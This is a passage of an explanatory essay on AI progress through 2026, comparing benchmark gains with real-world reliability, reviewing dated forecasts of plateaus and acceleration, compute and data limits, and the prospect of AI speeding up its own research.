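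Another reply is that the ECI is the wrong index to convert. It was not designed to measure task length, and the converted horizon of 26.7 hours looks too long. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 working hours, their 80% horizon would be four to seven hours, based on the slopes METR found for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. That cuts the 133-fold gap to between 19-fold and 36-fold. The choice of index therefore accounts for much of Naam's largest number, but the remaining gap is about as large as the 33-fold one.

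Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, so critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. Epoch AI's November test gives this some support, because Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on real work. But Fable 5.2 also fell short of the employee standard, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable records. Anthropic's internal horizons could be several times longer than OpenAI's and still be shorter than benchmarks imply.

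Naam is therefore right about the present gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, though 20- to 40-fold is better supported than 100-fold. The claim that real-world progress is slow depends on the success rate chosen, since OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at 50% and very little at 80%. METR itself has found that models do much worse on tasks that call for judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

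### More code than software

Agents have completed some very large software projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, spending about $120,000 on AI. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

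The results across the industry are less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

These findings are compatible because a rewrite avoids much of what makes new software slow to produce. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results. Nobody has to find out what customers want or persuade them to try an unfamiliar product.

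Speeding up coding alone has a limited effect on releases, because the rest of the work still takes as long. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, developers can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only 56% more. Further gains would have to come from faster testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

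If downloads are a fair measure of the benefit to users, users gained much less than the increase in code suggests. The extra code may still have been useful, since developers may have put more improvements into each release or written tools only for themselves.

### Who checks the work

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, gives a broader explanation for such delays. It separates advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in areas such as medicine have serious consequences. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from the electric motor because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers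 around it.

The reliability study distinguishes between systems whose work a person checks and systems that act alone, which helps explain why some uses have spread much faster than others. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants that still made many mistakes, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A customer-service agent that acts alone has no such safeguard. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

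AI Futures' *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. OpenAI's researchers support its case, since within seven months they doubled or tripled the share of long tasks that agents finish alone. But they are AI experts at a company that can rebuild its procedures around each new model. Elsewhere, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but it could also occur because the models cannot do the whole task.

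### A plateau in capability or a lag in engineering

The evidence from 2026 points to rising capability without a matching gain in dependability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI, a benchmark index, in November. Accuracy rose quickly over two years, but consistency with a fixed harness changed little, and OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of their longer tasks unaided. If capability had levelled off while engineering matured, benchmark indices would have been flat while agents became steadily more dependable.

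Capability has improved faster than reliability, but engineering accounts for only part of the gap. A harness could have rejected an experiment in which 22% of the runs returned nothing, since a program can count missing answers. A check for which finding is important, or for when a chart is too crowded, would be much harder to write. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and are therefore harder to describe. Weaknesses that are hard to describe are also hard to check for. Even in software repair, where checks are easiest to write, a year of better harnesses barely raised an unchanged model's score.

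OpenAI's record of interventions gives a rough idea of how much better engineering could still improve results. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help, so removing the need for that help would have more than doubled the number that agents completed alone. How much of this gain is possible without a more capable model depends on what the people were doing. Better engineering could replace them if they were supplying a missing password or restarting a stalled program, but OpenAI would probably need a better model if they were telling the agent that its approach was wrong.

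## Forecasts of plateaus and acceleration, and how they have fared

Better engineering would have to replace new capability only if capability levelled off, and people have repeatedly predicted such a plateau since late 2024. Others have predicted sudden acceleration. Several of these forecasts gave dates, so they can be compared with what happened.

### The end of pretraining

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said that pretraining as then practised would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train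 on. He expected other methods to take over, such as agents, synthetic data and more computation for each answer. Many readers nevertheless took the news as a sign that AI as a whole had stalled.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored below o1, an older reasoning model. The perplexity figures that OpenAI published much later support the gloomy reports, but they also show that the slowdown in pretraining was temporary. Perplexity improved only slowly until February 2026 and much faster afterwards.

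Overall capability kept rising. The record ECI score was 136.6 in September 2024, and Bogaart and colleagues give 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a gain of 37 points in 26 months. In the 18 months before September 2024, the gain was 10 points. Sutskever's forecast about the method held for over a year, but the broader inference that AI would stall was wrong almost immediately.

### GPT-5

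GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a muted reception. Wildeford thought, in *GPT-5*, that o1 and o3 had shocked people the way GPT-4 did, but the other releases since GPT-4 had been incremental. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, took GPT-5 as evidence that AGI was not imminent. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* objected that Krishnan had offered little support for this beyond GPT-5.

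*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported at the time that METR had measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released a little under four months earlier, had reached 1 hour 32 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about six and a half months. GPT-5 was therefore close to the trend since 2019 and disappointing only compared with the faster pace of the previous year.

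By November 2025, the 80% horizon seemed to have stalled. It was 20 minutes for o3, 25 for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month. A commenter on tdo's post saw GPT-5's score as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, which the commenter took to require about 4 hours by the end of 2025. The horizon did not reach 4 hours by then, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that it reached 3 hours in April 2026. METR added tasks to its test in the meantime, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a plateau forecast based on the three earlier scores would have failed within five months.

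### The jump that did not come

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt writes that he had thought models could plausibly reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought they might also get much larger training runs to work. Companies pursued both, but the best horizon was less than a third of the 8 hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, somewhat faster than before, and Greenblatt thought even this faster pace might be a one-time bump from o3.

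He therefore lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years or so, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

Some people replied that companies had trained on poor-quality tasks and that better tasks would soon produce the missing jump. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale*, Greenblatt considered this unlikely too. A commenter on the first article also suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. A model's capability at release can depend on the company's commercial plans as much as on the limits of its methods.

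Greenblatt's revised forecast was too slow. A doubling time of 170 days gives about 15 hours by November 2026 if it starts from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, or 24 hours if it starts from the higher figure that METR later assigned to GPT-5. The latest models can complete tasks of about a working week, which the forecast placed in the middle of 2027. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was also too low, but she overcorrected after Opus 4.6 by raising her guess to more than 100 hours.

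### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared many forecasts with the results and found that most had been too slow.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
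| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (expert forecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was about famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

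Todd attributes many of the errors to the fact that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. His own forecasts therefore often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then stayed on the new one. Under the punctuated model, forecasters should go wrong by following the recent trend, but these forecasts were too low because people doubted that the trend would continue.

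The scorecard overrepresents mathematics and programming, though, where answers are easy to check and progress has been fastest. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic's best-known forecast is now due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so the forecast looks good in that field. But in November models still could not do Epoch AI's routine work as well as an employee, and most disciplines depend on such work.

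### Is the speed-up since 2024 temporary?

The most careful argument for a coming slowdown is that progress sped up for a reason that should run out. Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, so developers could multiply it many times while adding little to total training compute. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises the total by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5.

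Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned in May 2025 that progress in reasoning models might slow. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's, and the two releases were only about four months apart. At that pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then fall to about 4-fold a year, the rate for training compute in general, and progress might slow with it. The article added that better data or methods, rather than more compute, could have produced much of the progress so far.

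In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much models gain from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed scores on a mathematics contest rising from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, and from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord concluded that matching the second gain through training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated more roughly that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase. Developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, but doing so again would multiply the whole cost by a million. Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a further tenfold increase, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

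Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that these slopes came from a few points on charts with the numbers removed from one axis. In one small-scale experiment, a better training algorithm had more than doubled the slope. Epoch also doubted that long answers would stay expensive. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) has since estimated the average fall in cost at 13-fold a year across five benchmarks.

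Most proponents of the argument expected the slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate put it around the middle of the year. The last tenfold increase that Ord considered cheap would have taken only a few months at the earlier pace. In early 2026, some forecasters still thought that growth in time horizons would begin to slow that year and return to doubling every seven months in 2027.

The slowdown has not yet appeared. The ECI record rose by 13 points in the year to September 2025 and by 24 points in the next 14 months, the latter a rate of about 21 points a year. That rate is inflated because the period ends on the day of a new record, but it was still between 16 and 17 points a year on the day before Fable 5.2 came out. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Progress did look slow in the half-year to September 2026, when the ECI record rose by only 3.9 points, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable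 5.2 then added 11.5 points in about ten weeks.

The predicted slowdown could still come, but later. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. If so, the industry's fast period has lasted longer because its leading companies made this gain at different times, and it should end once no large company is left to catch up. Progress from reinforcement learning may also have slowed when predicted, with faster progress in pretraining hiding the slowdown. That would reverse what happened in 2024, when reasoning models hid a slowdown in pretraining. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because companies do not publish how they divide compute between the two stages.

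Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave a different reason to doubt short-term progress. Companies were buying practice environments from suppliers to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that a system close to learning the way people do would not need such training. The benchmark gains of 2026 do not refute this argument, because training on many separate skills could have produced them.

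### Limits on compute, power, money and data

Progress could also plateau if inputs that every method needs, such as computing capacity, grow more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. They see hints of a further slowdown but cannot tell whether it is just a lull between generations of chips.

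Money is probably the tightest of these limits. The compute of the largest training systems has grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022, while their cost has grown about 6-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for only a doubling every two years, so if budgets stopped growing, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year. A system that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs an AI company roughly $10 billion a year. Staying on the trend would take a system of about five gigawatts by 2028.

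Text may run short at around the same time. A training run on the scale expected between 2028 and 2030 could use 200 to 300 trillion distinct tokens, more than developers are likely to find in natural text. Reinforcement learning needs difficult problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI pointed out in its 2025 article that the supply of these is limited too.

To estimate how much a compute slowdown could matter, suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, and all 14 points depend on compute. If equal multiples of compute always bring equal gains, g-fold annual growth in compute yields 14 × ln g / ln 4.1 points a year. The last column of the table instead assumes that only half of the 14 points depend on compute.

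| Yearly growth in compute | ECI points a year if all progress depends on compute | ECI points a year if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 14 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| None | 0 | 7.0 |

At 4 points a year, progress equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take five years instead of 17 months. Even this would be a slowdown rather than a plateau, because the record would keep rising.

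The assumption that all progress depends on compute is extreme, because it implies that better data and training methods would add nothing if compute stopped growing. But Epoch AI observed that capability had improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. The assumption is closer to the truth if important inventions help only at larger scale, as the transformer did, or if researchers cannot find new methods without ever more compute for experiments.

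If training slowed, gains could also come from elsewhere. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies could use the added inference capacity to run more copies of existing models, including copies that do AI research.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The opposing forecast is that AI research done by AI will outweigh all these limits. It gained support in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

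The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts the most, and its record over the previous year shows how unstable such forecasts are. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less speed-up from AI along the way. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a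 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then estimate the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
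| Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on data from one company, and several rely on its employees' opinions of their own productivity.

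The February 2027 date in the last row is also questionable because it comes from the few runs of the full model that happened to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave that speed-up a chance of less than 4%. Someone who trusted the model, and thought METR's findings five times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not, should now give it a probability of only about 17%. The forecasters were entitled to decide that the model was wrong, and they discuss several possible reasons, but their date still relies on it. In a typical run that fit, AI's research judgment already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

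Cotra reaches a similar date with a shorter argument. If AI lets researchers do in a month what used to take a year, the better models they produce should soon make them faster still. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning also gives a reason for doubt, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed. Progress speeds up further only if the help grows faster than that.

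### Where the feedback could weaken

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. That acceleration would require more capable AI to supply much more research labour, the labour to raise total research effort, and the effort to produce more capable AI.

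Suppose each of these stages multiplies the size of an improvement by some factor. With factors of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.9, each trip round the loop produces a gain about 1.2 times as large as the last, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of compute for experiments cut the second factor to 0.6, each gain would be about 0.8 times as large as the last, and the acceleration would fade even though AI was still supplying plenty of labour.

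Davidson has become much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large increase in useful labour. The third stage also looks a little stronger, because reinforcement learning let the same effort produce more progress. The loop is still most likely to weaken at the second stage. If labour alone has roughly doubled the pace of progress, compute cannot be the strict bottleneck that some economists have described. It could still become one later, particularly if many of the best methods work only at ever larger scale.

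Some evidence suggests that such a bottleneck already exists. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost levelled off by the autumn while the use of AI rose sharply, and in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its code. However, Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a second obstacle, the months it takes to train each new generation of models, but argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten both training runs and experiments.

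Even if the loop fades, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast as it would otherwise be, so a limit on acceleration does not imply a plateau.

### What would count against each forecast

If the ECI trend for reasoning models continues, it will reach about 182 in November 2027. Growth of 4 points a year from Fable 5.2's score would give 178, and growth of 28 points a year, twice the recent trend, would give 202. A record near 200 would be strong evidence against a slowdown. The forecasts of 178 and 182 are too close to tell apart, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the start of 2027 was already ten points wide. By November 2028, growth of 4 points a year would give 182 and the reasoning-model trend would give 196, far enough apart to show whether the faster trend had ended.

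The claim that the acceleration is temporary could be disproved sooner if companies disclosed how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pretraining and progress stays fast for another year, the small starting base cannot explain the continued speed. If progress instead slowed soon after the two became equal, that would support the claim, even if the slowdown came a year or two later than predicted.

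The AI Futures forecasts fail if nobody deliberately slows development and 2027 still ends without AI that can replace the best human researchers. Anthropic's own index would give an earlier warning. If Anthropic's staff report growing productivity gains during 2027 but the index rises no faster than it did in 2026, extra labour is no longer producing extra progress, and Cotra's extrapolation has failed at the stage Davidson considers most doubtful.
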